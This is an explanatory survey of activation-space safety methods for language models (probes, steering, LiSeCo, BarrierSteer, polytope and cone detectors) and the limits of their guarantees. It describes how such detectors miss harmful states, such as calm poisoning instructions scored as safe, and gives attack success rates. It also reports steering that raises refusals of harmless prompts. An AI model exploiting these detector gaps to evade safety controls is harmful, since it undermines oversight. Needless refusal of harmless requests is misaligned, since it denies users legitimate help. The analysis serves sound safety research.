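# Safe regions of activation space defined by learned concept detectors, and what guarantees over them certify

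## What is a safe region of a model's internal activations?

Before a language model produces a word, it computes a long series of numerical vectors, called its internal activations. A safe region is a set of these vectors that someone has designated as acceptable. Several methods try to make a model safer by checking whether its activations lie in the safe region and correcting them when they don't. Some come with a proof that the corrected activations stay inside. The idea comes from control engineering, where safe sets help keep cars and walking robots safe. Most of the difficulties in applying it to language models arise because nobody knows which activations are dangerous, whereas in textbook control problems the engineer knows which states are dangerous.

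### Activations, layers and tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that the model holds for a given token after a given layer is the *activation* at that layer and token position. Each layer has two parts. Attention draws in information from the earlier tokens, and a small neural network (the MLP) then works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector they received. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer computes

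h′ = h + Attention(h)

h(next) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector, so anyone who runs the model can read that vector at a chosen layer, replace it, or add to it, and the later layers then compute from the altered vector (*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, 2026). Every method that corrects activations relies on this access.

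After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. It draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Generating text therefore traces a path through activation space, which can be described in two ways. *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) follows the activation through the layers while the model computes a single token. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) follows the activation at a fixed layer from one generated token to the next. The model's weights determine every step through the layers, but each step between tokens involves a random draw, so the path from token to token can differ between runs with the same prompt.

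### Probes and steering directions

Suppose, for the sake of a picture, that activations had two coordinates instead of thousands. A researcher collects texts that people have labelled toxic or harmless, runs them through the model and plots the activation of each as a point. If the toxic points cluster in one part of the plane and the harmless points in another, a straight line may separate them. A *probe* is a small classifier that finds such a line. The usual linear kind computes

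probability of toxic = σ(w·x + b)

where x is the activation, w and b are numbers fitted to the labelled examples, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Take w = (1, 2) and b = −4. The probe then gives the state (1, 1) a 27% probability of being toxic and the state (3, 2) a 95% probability. The boundary, where the probability is exactly one half, is the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 4. In a real model the line becomes a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space, but the arithmetic is the same.

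A *steering direction* is a vector that researchers use to change the model's behaviour. A common way to compute one, which *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes, is to subtract the average activation of one group of examples from that of another. *Angular Steering* (2025) lists the two popular ways to use the result: adding a multiple of the direction to the activation, or removing the activation's component along it. If the toxic examples in the picture average (3, 2) and the harmless ones (1, 1), the steering direction is (2, 1). Subtracting three quarters of it from the state (3, 2) gives (1.5, 1.25), which lies on the probe's line. The steering direction (2, 1) is not parallel to the probe's own direction (1, 2), so two reasonable methods can produce different directions for what is supposedly the same concept, even from the same examples.

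Probes and steering directions are both kinds of *concept detector*, meaning any learned function that scores an activation for a concept. (A steering direction becomes a detector once one measures how far an activation lies along it.)

### Why a straight line might be enough

The case for such simple detectors rests on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model's activation for the Matterhorn, which would lie far along the directions for "peak", "pyramid" and "symmetry" at once, and perhaps along one for the mountain itself. The idea owes much to a 2013 finding that in some language models, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman".

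*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak form, that some are. The strong form has clear counterexamples. For instance, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. Many cases support the weak form, but it is so loose that hardly any result could refute it, and evidence that one feature is a direction does not show that another is.

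In one case Lee and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model on records of the board game Othello and tried to recover the board position from its activations. Probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", accuracy at one layer rose to 99%. The activations had contained the information all along, but the model did not encode the distinction between black and white linearly. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only for a particular model, location in the model, definition of the feature and dataset. A safe region defined by a linear probe is subject to the same four conditions.

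The evidence that linear probes can detect toxicity is fairly good. Cheng and Amo Alonso trained a probe at every layer of three models and found about 90% accuracy on held-out texts, compared with about 80% for negative sentiment. The correct answers in the toxicity test came from another neural network, an off-the-shelf toxicity scorer, so the 90% measures agreement with the scorer and only indirectly agreement with people. Detecting a concept accurately also doesn't guarantee clean control over it. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) accept that activation space has structure but call the methods that exploit it "often brittle".

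### What control engineers mean by a safe set

In control engineering, the *state* of a system is the list of quantities that determine what it can do next, such as a robot's position and speed. A safe set is a set of states, and engineers usually describe it with a function h that is zero or positive on the set and negative everywhere else. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) call a system safe with respect to such a set if every trajectory that starts inside the set stays inside. This property is called *forward invariance*, and researchers have studied the conditions for it since the 1940s.

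Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, gives a simple case. A robot moves along a line towards a wall. The obvious safe set contains every state in which the distance p to the wall is at least zero, but that set is too generous, because the robot cannot stop at once. If it approaches at speed v and can brake at no more than u, it needs a distance of v²/(2u) to come to rest. The approaching states that really are safe satisfy

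p − v²/(2u) ≥ 0

A robot that approaches a wall at 4 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 4 metres to stop. If it starts braking 5 metres away, it stops with a metre to spare, but at 3 metres a collision is already certain, even though the robot hasn't touched the wall yet.

Everything in this inequality can be measured, so two engineers who disagree about the set can settle the question with a tape measure and a stopwatch. The distance is in metres, the braking power is in the robot's specifications, and the wall was there before anyone wrote the controller. A proof of invariance has physical meaning only if the set contains no failure state, which Derajić states as a separate condition. That condition is easy to overlook here because it is trivial to check. The braking distance is never negative, so any approaching state that satisfies the inequality has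 p ≥ 0. If the model of the robot's motion is right, proving that the robot stays in the set therefore proves that it doesn't hit the wall.

### Nobody can write down the harmful set

In a language model, the equivalent of the wall would have to be the set of activations from which the model goes on to write something harmful, and there is no formula for that set.

A safe region is hard to define partly because harm has no formula, even in text. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) borrow from control theory to define a set of undesired responses. Once a response becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever text follows, just as a robot that has hit an obstacle cannot undo the collision. They acknowledge that nobody can list every response in this set, so they use a judge instead, which may be a blacklist of words, a trained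 classifier or a human moderator. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) compare a rule for a robot, "don't touch the stove", with instructions such as "be empathetic", which somebody must first turn into a test that a machine can run. They add that the same reply may support one person and harm another.

Even with a perfect definition of safe text, we would still need a map from activation vectors to the texts that follow from them to identify which activations are safe. The only exact map is the model itself.

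To define a safe region, researchers collect activations from texts that people or other classifiers have labeled harmful or harmless, fit a detector to them, and treat its boundary as the region's edge. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) studied classifiers that screen text for toxicity, and enclosed the activations of 9,900 toxic texts in the smallest box that would hold them. A box that is too large includes harmless activations, while one that is too small misses harmful ones. For the classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B, the box contained only 23% of the activations from new toxic texts. The paper attributes this to the way the larger model scatters its representations of harm. Geometry probably explains some of it too, since a point falls outside the box if it exceeds the range in any one of several thousand coordinates.

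### The intended region and the learned region

It helps to distinguish two sets of activations. For a fixed layer and token position, let q(x) be the probability that the model's output is harmful, given that the activation there is x.

- The *intended safe region* is the set of activations with q(x) ≤ ε, where ε is the level of risk that the operator accepts.
- The *learned safe region* is the set of activations that the detector scores as acceptable. In the two-dimensional picture it is the side of the line where x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 4.

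The intended region is defined in terms of a chance because an activation does not settle what the model will write. One reason is that the model samples its tokens at random. Nazeri and colleagues ran the same prompt through the same model at two settings of the temperature, a number that controls how readily the model picks less likely tokens. They observed no harmful responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0. These counts are small, but temperature certainly changes the odds of each token and leaves the prompt's activations unchanged. The same activations therefore carry different risks at different temperatures, so the intended region shifts when the temperature changes, while the wall stays fixed.

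The other reason is context, because later tokens attend to the representations of all the earlier ones, as *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) notes in explaining how steering takes effect. Two conversations could arrive at the same vector at one layer and position and still continue differently because their vectors at earlier positions differ. The robot's position and speed are all the state that matters for avoiding the wall, but a single activation is only part of a language model's state. So q(x) is an average over the contexts in which x occurs, and it depends on who is using the model and for what.

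The intended region is still meaningful, because one can estimate q(x) by letting the model continue many times from the contexts that produce x and having a judge count the harmful results. Detectors are still useful too, because activations carry information about what the model will write. *ForeSight* (2026) trains a predictor on the activations after the first generated token to tell whether the finished response will be harmful, using labels from an outside evaluator. But proofs need a region defined by a formula, so they use the learned region rather than the intended one, which is available only through samples and judges.

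A detector can mistakenly place a harmful state inside the learned region or a harmless state outside it. In the picture, calm instructions for poisoning someone, with no rude words, might land at (2, 0.5). The probe gives them a 27% probability of toxicity, so the *controller* (the rule that changes activations when they lie outside the region) does nothing, and the model produces the harmful text even though every statement in the proof remains true. A history lesson that quotes a slur might land at (2, 2), where the probe gives a probability of 88%. The controller then alters the activation unnecessarily, which makes the answer somewhat worse. Moving the line towards the harmless points reduces the first kind of mistake but increases the second.

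Roboticists who learn safe sets from data face a similar problem. Derajić warns that a small error near the boundary can label an unsafe state as safe, and that low error on sampled states guarantees nothing about the states between them. In the dissertation's partial remedy, the controller computes the distance to the obstacle directly, and the network learns only a correction, such as the braking distance, that can reduce this distance but never increase it. No state inside the represented obstacle can then count as safe, however inaccurate the network is. This requires an exact distance to start from, and no such quantity exists for harmful text.

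If the learned region lies wholly inside the intended one, a proof that the activations stay in the learned region also applies to the intended region, up to the accepted risk ε. In the wall example, one line of algebra proved this inclusion. For a language model, the usual evidence is a detector's accuracy on labelled examples, which falls well short of proving inclusion. This leaves open what a proof about the learned region establishes about the intended one.

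## How is the region built from probes and steering directions?

The simplest learned region uses one direction in activation space and one or two limits on how far an activation can lie along it. More elaborate regions use several flat boundaries, curved boundaries, or a boundary that encloses the harmful examples. In every case a researcher fits the boundary to labelled text, so the labels matter at least as much as the boundary's shape.

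### A range along one direction

Let v be a steering direction scaled to length one. The product v·x measures how far the activation x lies along it, and limits on that number define a region:

lower limit ≤ v·x ≤ upper limit

Setting a lower and an upper limit on v·x, the dot product of a direction v and an activation x, gives a slab between two parallel flat surfaces. With only one limit, the region is everything on one side of a surface. The 2026 work on the "Assistant Axis", a direction associated with a model's usual assistant persona, uses a limit of this kind, called *activation capping*. Since v·x has no natural unit, the limit has to come from data, such as the values that occur in ordinary conversations.

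The direction can come from a difference of averages or from a probe, and in the two-dimensional picture these gave (2, 1) and (1, 2). Linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method from the 1930s, explains how the two can be related. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, use it to compute

w = S⁻¹(average of unsafe − average of safe)

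where S describes how widely the examples scatter around the average of their own group. Suppose the scatter (the variance) is 2 along the first coordinate and 0.5 along the second. Dividing the difference (2, 1) by these numbers gives (1, 2), the probe's direction. The correction gives less weight to a coordinate in which the examples vary a lot anyway. Ermellino and colleagues compute such a direction at every layer from 500 labelled prompts, keep the layer that best separates 100 others, and train an ordinary linear probe there. They use the probe to flag prompts and don't alter any activations.

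In LiSeCo, the method of Cheng and Amo Alonso, the limits are in units of a score. The probe at layer t computes f(x) = σ(w·x), with its own w for each layer, and the region is

α_min ≤ f(x) ≤ α_max

Because σ always increases, this is again a slab, with limits ln(α/(1 − α)) on w·x. The training loss for one text is the cross-entropy

−[a ln f(x) + (1 − a) ln(1 − f(x))]

where a is the toxicity score of the text, between 0 and 1. The loss is smallest when the probe's output equals a. For toxicity, Cheng and Amo Alonso took 30,000 online comments from a public dataset called Jigsaw, trained on 80% of them and validated on the rest. For sentiment they used a mixture of film reviews, tweets, and Yelp and Amazon reviews. A probe that tells English from Spanish was more accurate than either, at nearly 100%. They represent each text by the activation at its last token, the only position that can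 attend to the whole text, and they enforce a separate region at every layer after the eighth.

These probes learn to score text the model has just read, but the safe region is meant to describe what the model will write next. The two can be quite different, since a model that has just read an insult may object to it.

### Several flat boundaries

A single flat boundary works badly if different harms lie in different directions. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, therefore use several at once. Their Safety Polytope is the set of states that satisfy

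φ_k·f ≤ ξ_k for every k from 1 to K

Each inequality allows one half of the space, and its boundary is a *facet* of the region. In the two-dimensional picture, the probe's inequality, x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 4, wrongly admits the calm instructions for poisoning someone at (2, 0.5). A second inequality, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1, excludes them, since 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and still admits the harmless average (1, 1). Adding facets can exclude more harmful activations but can't readmit harmless ones, so the history lesson at (2, 2), which the probe wrongly excludes, remains outside.

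Chen and colleagues fit the facets with a hinge loss, a penalty that is zero once an example is on the correct side by a margin m and grows in proportion to the shortfall otherwise:

- safe example: the sum over all k of max(0, m + φ_k·f − ξ_k)
- unsafe example: max(0, m − φ_z·f + ξ_z), for one facet z

Safe examples must satisfy every facet, and unsafe ones must violate at least one. With a margin of m = 0.5, the poisoning example adds nothing to the loss because it violates the second facet by 0.5. A harmless state at (1.8, 1) satisfies both facets but is only 0.2 from each limit, so it adds 0.3 to the loss for each facet. The loss also penalises large weights and dense features.

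The choice of z matters because a poor choice might assign every unsafe example to one facet. The algorithm first assigns each unsafe example to the facet it violates most, then randomly moves examples to other facets they also violate until they are reasonably spread out. Chen and colleagues call this procedure heuristic and report that many facets are still rarely used.

The symbol f stands for the features that a "concept encoder" computes from the activation, a step meant to stop one facet from responding to several unrelated harms. The encoder applies a linear layer to produce 16,384 features and sets the negative ones to zero. Because of this zeroing, facets that are flat in feature space can bend in activation space.

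The polytope derives from a more rigorous construction. Chen and colleagues start from a result about learning constraints from demonstrations: if costs are linear in known features, any mixture of behaviours known to be safe is also safe, so the region spanned by safe demonstrations contains nothing unsafe. Computing this region exactly is infeasible for activations, because the standard algorithm's running time grows as the number of examples raised to half the dimension, which is a power of 2,048 for an activation with 4,096 coordinates. They train a classifier instead, and I think this loses more than exactness. The classifier's region isn't limited to the span of the safe examples. It extends until a facet bounds it, so it can include places where nobody has collected any examples.

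### Curved boundaries and a smooth minimum

BarrierSteer, the method of Tran and colleagues, replaces each facet by a small neural network b_k that takes an activation and returns a single number. The region consists of the activations for which b_k(x) ≥ 0 for every k, so a high score now means safe. By default there are four networks with five layers each, reading the activation at layer 20 of the language model. The training loss is

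sum over safe states of Σ_k max(0, −b_k(x)) + λ × sum over unsafe states of max(0, min_k b_k(x) + m)

As with the polytope, safe states must pass every test and unsafe states must fail at least one. Here the minimum selects the network whose test an unsafe state comes closest to failing, or fails most clearly, so no separate assignment step is necessary. The weight λ sets the penalty for a missed unsafe state relative to that for a false alarm.

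Curved boundaries seem to work better than flat ones, although the evidence is mixed. Tran and colleagues trained one boundary for each of 14 risk categories and merged them to control Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model. Its rate of harmful responses fell from 22.8% to 0.9% with neural boundaries and to 2.9% with linear ones trained on the same data. Chen and colleagues had found the opposite on Ministral-8B when they replaced their polytope with an ordinary neural classifier. The classifier was more accurate on test data (92.9% against 90.8%), but 60% of attempts in one automated attack succeeded against it, compared with 2% against the polytope. Their classifier used a cross-entropy loss and a gradient search for the correction, while BarrierSteer, the method from Tran and colleagues, uses a hinge loss and a direct formula. Neither paper shows which of these differences matters.

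To merge several boundaries into one, the obvious choice is the smallest of the scores, but the minimum has kinks where one network takes over from another, and the control rule needs a smooth function. Tran and colleagues use

B(x) = −(1/κ) ln Σ_k exp(−κ b_k(x))

B is never larger than the smallest score, so B ≥ 0 implies that every score is at least zero. But B can be lower than the smallest score by up to ln(K)/κ. For example, if two boundaries give a state scores of 0.2 and 1.0, B is almost exactly 0.2 when κ = 10 but about −0.17 when κ = 1. In the second case, the state lies outside the merged region even though both networks accept it.

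This shortfall is negligible in the main experiments, where four boundaries and κ = 100 limit it to at most 0.014. The 14 merged boundaries used κ = 0.01, for which the shortfall can reach 264. If all 14 scores were equal, each would have to exceed 264 for the merged function to classify the state as safe, and the loss doesn't push scores nearly that high. The merged region is therefore probably very small or empty. The published algorithm corrects a state only when at least one separate score is negative, so the merged function mainly determines the direction and size of the correction.

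The harmful rate rose from 0.9% at κ = 0.01 to 9.0% at κ = 5, which suggests to me that much of the good result comes from strong, broad corrections rather than an accurately placed boundary. Such corrections can also lower scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In a different experiment, on Gemma-2-9B with a fixed steering strength, the MMLU score was 71% at κ = 100 and 44% at κ = 1.

### Cones around the harmful examples

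Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, change the shape again. They begin with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activation from the list. Its loss is

‖reconstruction − x‖² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the features)

The first term keeps information and the second keeps the list sparse. They then group the unsafe examples into clusters in this feature space and use the direction of each cluster's centre as the starting axis of a cone. For a feature vector z, a cone with tip p, axis u (of length one) and opening angle θ has the score

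s(z) = (z − p)·u − ‖z − p‖ cos θ

The score is positive when the direction from the cone's tip to z is within angle θ of the cone's axis. A state counts as unsafe if its score is positive for any cone, and safe otherwise. At θ = 90° the second term is zero and the cone becomes a half-space, so the polytope's facets are a special case.

Training the axis and the angle together often fails. When the axis is badly aimed, training tends to widen the angle, and a wide angle gives little information for correcting the axis, so the cone flattens into a half-space. Uehara and colleagues therefore train the axis first, then the angle, then both. On one model, the lowest accuracy for any harm category was 53.5% with a simpler two-step schedule and at least 93% with three steps.

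For the same tip and axis, a cone excludes less than a half-space, so the safe region is larger. The test results fit this. When Uehara and colleagues trained on all harm categories together, the cones classified 95.3% of examples correctly on average across the categories, compared with 93.4% for the polytope. The gain came from false alarms, which fell from 7.9% to 3.8%, while the share of unsafe examples missed rose slightly, from 5.3% to 5.7%. Missed examples are the more serious error for a guarantee. The comparison also somewhat favours the cones, because only their axes were normalised to a common length.

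Nobody has yet shown what a controller built on these cones would do. Uehara and colleagues tested the cones only as classifiers, on data similar to the training data, but they tried a polytope as a filter on 482 prompts to Qwen2-1.5B. It raised the share of harmful requests blocked from 82.4% to 84.1% and lowered the share of helpful ones allowed from 96.5% to 89.3%. For most uses, that gain is too small to justify the loss.

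### From harm to a label

None of these losses measures harm directly. Someone first writes a policy defining which texts count as harmful. People or a classifier then apply the policy to examples, a training procedure fits a detector to the resulting labels, and an operator chooses a threshold on the detector's score. The proof about the region starts only after these steps, and each step can introduce a discrepancy that the proof doesn't account for.

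Policies differ on what counts as "unsafe". Ermellino and colleagues use a benchmark called PolyGuard, with over 100,000 prompts labelled under the policies of eight domains, including finance, law and social media. They build separate directions for separate domains because they don't regard safe and unsafe as fixed, universal categories. They measure their probes by F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The probes score above 0.90 on finance and law, but only in the mid-0.70s on social media. On a dataset of disguised hate speech, they reach only the low to mid-0.70s. The toxicity probes in LiSeCo reached about 90% accuracy on Jigsaw comments. The measures and models differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but I suspect that "toxicity" in the Jigsaw data largely means rude words, which are easier to detect.

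The next step, from policy to label, can have several stages. The Jigsaw comments already had labels, but Cheng and Amo Alonso rescored them with a classifier that other researchers had built on RoBERTa, an older language model, and trained on Jigsaw. The probe therefore learned from the classifier's scores rather than directly from the dataset's labels. A classifier can give graded scores, which a probe needs if its outputs between 0 and 1 are to be meaningful. The sentiment scores did vary continuously, but nearly all the toxicity scores were close to 0 or 1, so the probe had few examples of intermediate toxicity, such as 0.2, to learn from.

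### One label for every token

A label usually applies to a whole response, but a controller that works during generation must classify each token's activation. Tran and colleagues give every token the label of its response, "safe" or "unsafe". Chen and colleagues do the same when they train against attacks.

If a response turns out to be harmful, the label its third token inherits records what followed from that state in one run. The label is therefore a single sample of q(x), the probability of harm that defines the intended safe region. In this respect it is closer to the intended region than LiSeCo's score for text already read. Tran and colleagues defend this labelling by arguing that an activation summarises the prompt and everything written so far, so even an innocuous word carries information about its context.

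A single sample is weak evidence about a probability, and the label doesn't show which tokens are harmful. In a response of 200 tokens, for example, 30 might give the dangerous detail while the rest are a polite opening, background and a warning to be careful. All 200 activations go into the unsafe set, including those for the warning. If similar openings and warnings are common in harmless responses, the detector receives contradictory labels for similar states. If they are more common in harmful ones, it may learn to treat the warning as a sign of danger.

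Tran and colleagues obtain about 2.75 million labelled activations for each model from 320 harmful requests and nine attack methods. The activations within a response share one label and much of their content, so the number of independent judgements is far smaller. The share of unsafe activations also varies widely between models. It is 54% for Ministral-8B but less than 4% for Llama-2-7B, which resists the attacks better.

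### From the label to a threshold

With contradictory labels, the loss decides which side wins. Consider a single BarrierSteer boundary and a state that has the label "unsafe" in a fraction p of its occurrences. For scores between −m and 0, the expected loss is

(1 − p)(−b) + λp(b + m)

The expected loss has slope λp − (1 − p) in the score b, where p is the risk. If p is greater than 1/(1 + λ), the slope is positive and the best score is −m, outside the region. Otherwise the best score is 0, just inside. So even an ideal detector with unlimited data would draw the boundary at a risk of 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 that is 50%, and an operator who accepts a risk of only 1% would need λ = 99.

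That risk is also relative to the training data, which for BarrierSteer consist of responses to harmful requests, most of them disguised by an attack. In ordinary use, the same activation might lead to harm much less often. A score of zero therefore does not correspond to a fixed probability of harm, although it is the natural place for the boundary and the one Tran and colleagues use.

LiSeCo gave its best results when it allowed probe scores only between 0 and 0.005. Applied to the probe in the two-dimensional picture, this limit requires x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ −1.29, which excludes even the average harmless text at (1, 1). Real probes use thousands of coordinates and can give scores much closer to 0 or 1, and Cheng and Amo Alonso find that the method mostly leaves harmless continuations alone. The 0.005 limit is a setting that worked well in experiments. Although it looks like a probability, it doesn't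 mean that 0.5% of outputs are toxic. The share of toxic outputs fell as they lowered the limit but did not match it, and some toxic outputs remained even at the strictest settings.

### The same classifier labels and judges

Testing whether a region corresponds to harm requires a judge whose errors differ from those in the training labels. For toxicity and sentiment, Cheng and Amo Alonso use the same scorer to label the training texts and to evaluate the controlled model's output. In BarrierSteer, Tran and colleagues likewise label their training responses with the classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests and attacks, and use the same classifier to measure attack success rates and rates of harmful responses. They hold out 80 of the 400 HarmBench requests for testing, which shows whether the boundary works on new requests, but the classifier makes the same kinds of errors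 in training and testing.

Suppose a model writes 100 harmful responses and the classifier recognises 80 of them. The other 20 enter the training data as safe examples, and the loss pushes the boundary outwards to include them. If the controller then eliminates every response that the classifier would recognise as harmful, the reported harm is zero, even though the model may still produce the other 20.

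Some of the experiments avoid this circularity. To switch from English to Spanish, Cheng and Amo Alonso train on sentences whose language is known and judge the output with a separate language classifier, so a systematic error in the training labels could show up. Tran and colleagues also test whether the controlled model refuses 250 harmless prompts from the XSTest collection, and on Gemma-2-9B the refusal rate rose from 28% to 32%. This test can reveal harmless requests that the detector has learned to treat as dangerous, but not harmful responses that the classifier had labelled safe, which are the errors that would make the region too large.

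## What do the theorems about staying in the region prove?

Each theorem takes the learned region as given and describes what happens to the detector's score when a controller changes the activation. Most of the mathematics would also hold for a detector with random weights. The theorems differ mainly in how much they assume about the language model. LiSeCo's theorem assumes almost nothing, because the controller overwrites the activation, while the others need assumptions about how activations change.

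### The smallest correction that reaches the threshold

In LiSeCo, Cheng and Amo Alonso look for the smallest change θ to an activation x that brings the probe's score into the allowed range:

minimise ‖θ‖² subject to α_min ≤ σ(w·(x + θ)) ≤ α_max

Suppose the score is too high, and let s = ln(α_max/(1 − α_max)) be the value of w·x at the upper limit. Any change θ has a part along w and a part at right angles to it. The second part makes the change longer without affecting w·x, so the smallest change has none of it, and θ = c·w for some number c. Solving w·(x + c·w) = s for c gives their Theorem 4.1:

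θ = ((s − w·x)/‖w‖²) w

If the score is too low, the same formula applies with the lower limit. If the score is already in range, θ is zero.

In the two-dimensional picture, w = (1, 2) and the 50% line is w·x = 4, so s is 4 instead of 0 because that probe has a constant term. The toxic average (3, 2) has w·x = 7, and ‖w‖² = 5, so c = (4 − 7)/5 = −0.6 and θ = (−0.6, −1.2). This correction moves the state to (2.4, 0.8), which is on the line. The correction has length 1.34, while reaching the same line along the steering direction (2, 1) takes a step of length 1.68. With the strict limit of 0.005 that worked best in the experiments, the correction grows to (−1.66, −3.32), and the state lands at (1.34, −1.32), far from both the toxic and the harmless average.

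This conclusion holds for every input, including one designed by an attacker, because the formula moves any activation to a point with an acceptable score. When Cheng and Amo Alonso set narrow target ranges at various points from near 0 to near 1, the probes' scores after correction fell inside them on all three models, as follows from the arithmetic.

They first posed the harder problem of minimising the total correction over all layers while accounting for how a change at one layer affects the next. The layers are too nonlinear for that problem to have a formula for its solution, so they solve a separate problem at each layer. The total correction may then be larger than necessary, but the score still meets its limits at every controlled layer. The next layer can push the score outside its limits again, and the controller there brings it back. This repeated correction differs from forward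 invariance in control engineering, where the trajectory never leaves the set.

### From the score to the text

A separate result, Lemma C.1, covers the step from activations to text. Let F(x) be the score that the toxicity scorer gives to whatever the remaining layers produce from the activation x. The lemma assumes that

f(x) = F(x) for every x in the activation space

where f is the probe. If the controller keeps f(x) in the allowed range, then F(x) is in that range too, since the two are the same number. (The appendix states the conclusion as an equality, so that the outputs would fill the allowed range. In general they only have to lie within it, which is all that safety needs.)

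Training data cannot establish this condition. Each toxicity probe was trained on 24,000 texts, and in a space with thousands of coordinates, infinitely many functions agree with F at 24,000 points and disagree with it elsewhere. A test on held-out texts estimates how often the probe and the scorer agree on similar texts, but the lemma requires agreement at every point. Agreement matters most at the moved states, which may be unlike any state a training text produced, as with (1.34, −1.32).

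The condition also probably can't hold exactly. If the model always picks its most likely token and stops after 100 tokens, it can produce only finitely many texts, so F jumps between finitely many values, while the probe's score varies smoothly through every value between 0 and 1. Averaging over random draws would smooth F, but F would still depend on the activations of earlier tokens, which the probe doesn't take as input.

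Safety requires only the weaker condition that the learned region lies inside the intended one, but without further assumptions about F, finite data can't prove that either. Cheng and Amo Alonso call their assumption "rather strict", concede that it rarely holds in practice, and treat the link between controlled activations and controlled text as a hypothesis to test experimentally.

### The barrier condition

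A *barrier function* B is non-negative exactly on the safe region, and control engineers use it to limit how fast a state may approach the boundary. The usual condition is

dB/dt ≥ −r·B

where r is a positive number that the designer chooses. Let B be a robot's distance from a wall and r be 0.5 per second. At 10 metres the robot may approach at up to 5 metres per second, at 2 metres only at 1 metre per second, and at the wall not at all. Solving the inequality gives B(t) ≥ B(0)·e^(−rt), so a robot that starts with a positive distance always keeps one. If B starts out negative, the same inequality forces it to rise towards zero, quickly at first and then more slowly.

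To apply the condition, an engineer must know how the controller affects the state. By the chain rule, dB/dt is the gradient of B multiplied by the state's velocity. In a robot, that velocity follows from the laws of motion and the commands to the motors. No such simple law describes how a language model's activation changes from one token to the next.

Tran and colleagues deal with this in BarrierSteer by assuming the simplest possible dynamics, in which the controller sets the velocity u directly. They estimate the velocity that the activation would have had without control from two consecutive tokens, as x_t − x_(t−1), and choose the u closest to it that satisfies

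∇B(x_t)·u + r·B(x_t) ≥ 0

The corrected activation is x_(t−1) + u. Here B is the smooth minimum that merges the separate boundaries, and r is the steering strength. With a single merged boundary, the solution is a projection much like LiSeCo's, but it projects the velocity instead of the activation.

### What BarrierSteer's theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 assumes that B is differentiable with a continuous gradient and that, over a single step, the activation moves approximately as the simple dynamics predict. Writing x for the activation before the step and x′ for the one after it, the conclusion has two parts:

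- if B(x) ≥ 0, then B(x′) ≥ e^(−r)·B(x), so the state stays in the region;
- if B(x) < 0, then the violation −B(x′) is at most e^(−r) times as large as −B(x).

Tran and colleagues call the first property *local* forward invariance. The word "local" matters because the barrier condition constrains the velocity at one point, while each token moves the state by a full step. Suppose the region is a disc of radius 1, with B(x) = 1 − ‖x‖², and the state is on its edge at (1, 0). The velocity (0, 1) is tangent to the edge and satisfies the condition, but a full step in that direction leads to (1, 1), which is outside the disc. In continuous time, the velocity would turn with the boundary and the state would never leave.

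The theorem's guarantee for one token also doesn't extend to the next. After each correction, the transformer computes the next activation, and the simple dynamics don't predict where it will land. Tran and colleagues say they don't assume their approximation describes a whole trajectory, which is why they re-evaluate the barrier at every token. They prove a property of each correction, so the theorem doesn't cover the 199 jumps between activations in a 200-token response.

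For a state outside the region, the guaranteed progress can be very slow. The main experiments use r = 0.01, and e^(−0.01) is about 0.99, so the bound allows 99% of the violation to remain after one step. To shrink it to a tenth takes n steps, where

e^(−0.01n) = 0.1, so n = ln(10)/0.01 ≈ 230

A 200-token response could end before then. With r = 1, three steps would be enough, but the side effects are severe. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising the strength from 0.01 to 1 increased refusals of harmless prompts from 29% to 77% and cut the score on the MMLU knowledge test from 56% to 38%. It also reduced the success rate of an attack that adapts to the defence from 25% to 3%.

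BarrierSteer does far better at r = 0.01 than we would expect from this rate. On each of the four models, the nine standard attacks succeeded at most 1.3% of the time on average. This may be partly because the state in the proof flows onwards from x_t with velocity u, while the algorithm adds u to the previous state, x_(t−1).

In the two-dimensional picture, let B(x) = 4 − x₁ − 2x₂, and suppose the activation moves from (1, 1), where B is 1, to (3, 2), where B is −3. The closest permitted velocity is about (1.19, −0.61). Moving at this velocity from (3, 2) would bring B to −2.97, the promised 1% improvement. The algorithm instead starts from (1, 1) and lands at (2.19, 0.39), inside the region, where B = 1.03. In effect, it undoes the harmful part of the last step. But if the previous state had been (4, 2), where B is −4, the move to (3, 2) would already satisfy the condition, and the algorithm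 would leave the state there, outside the region.

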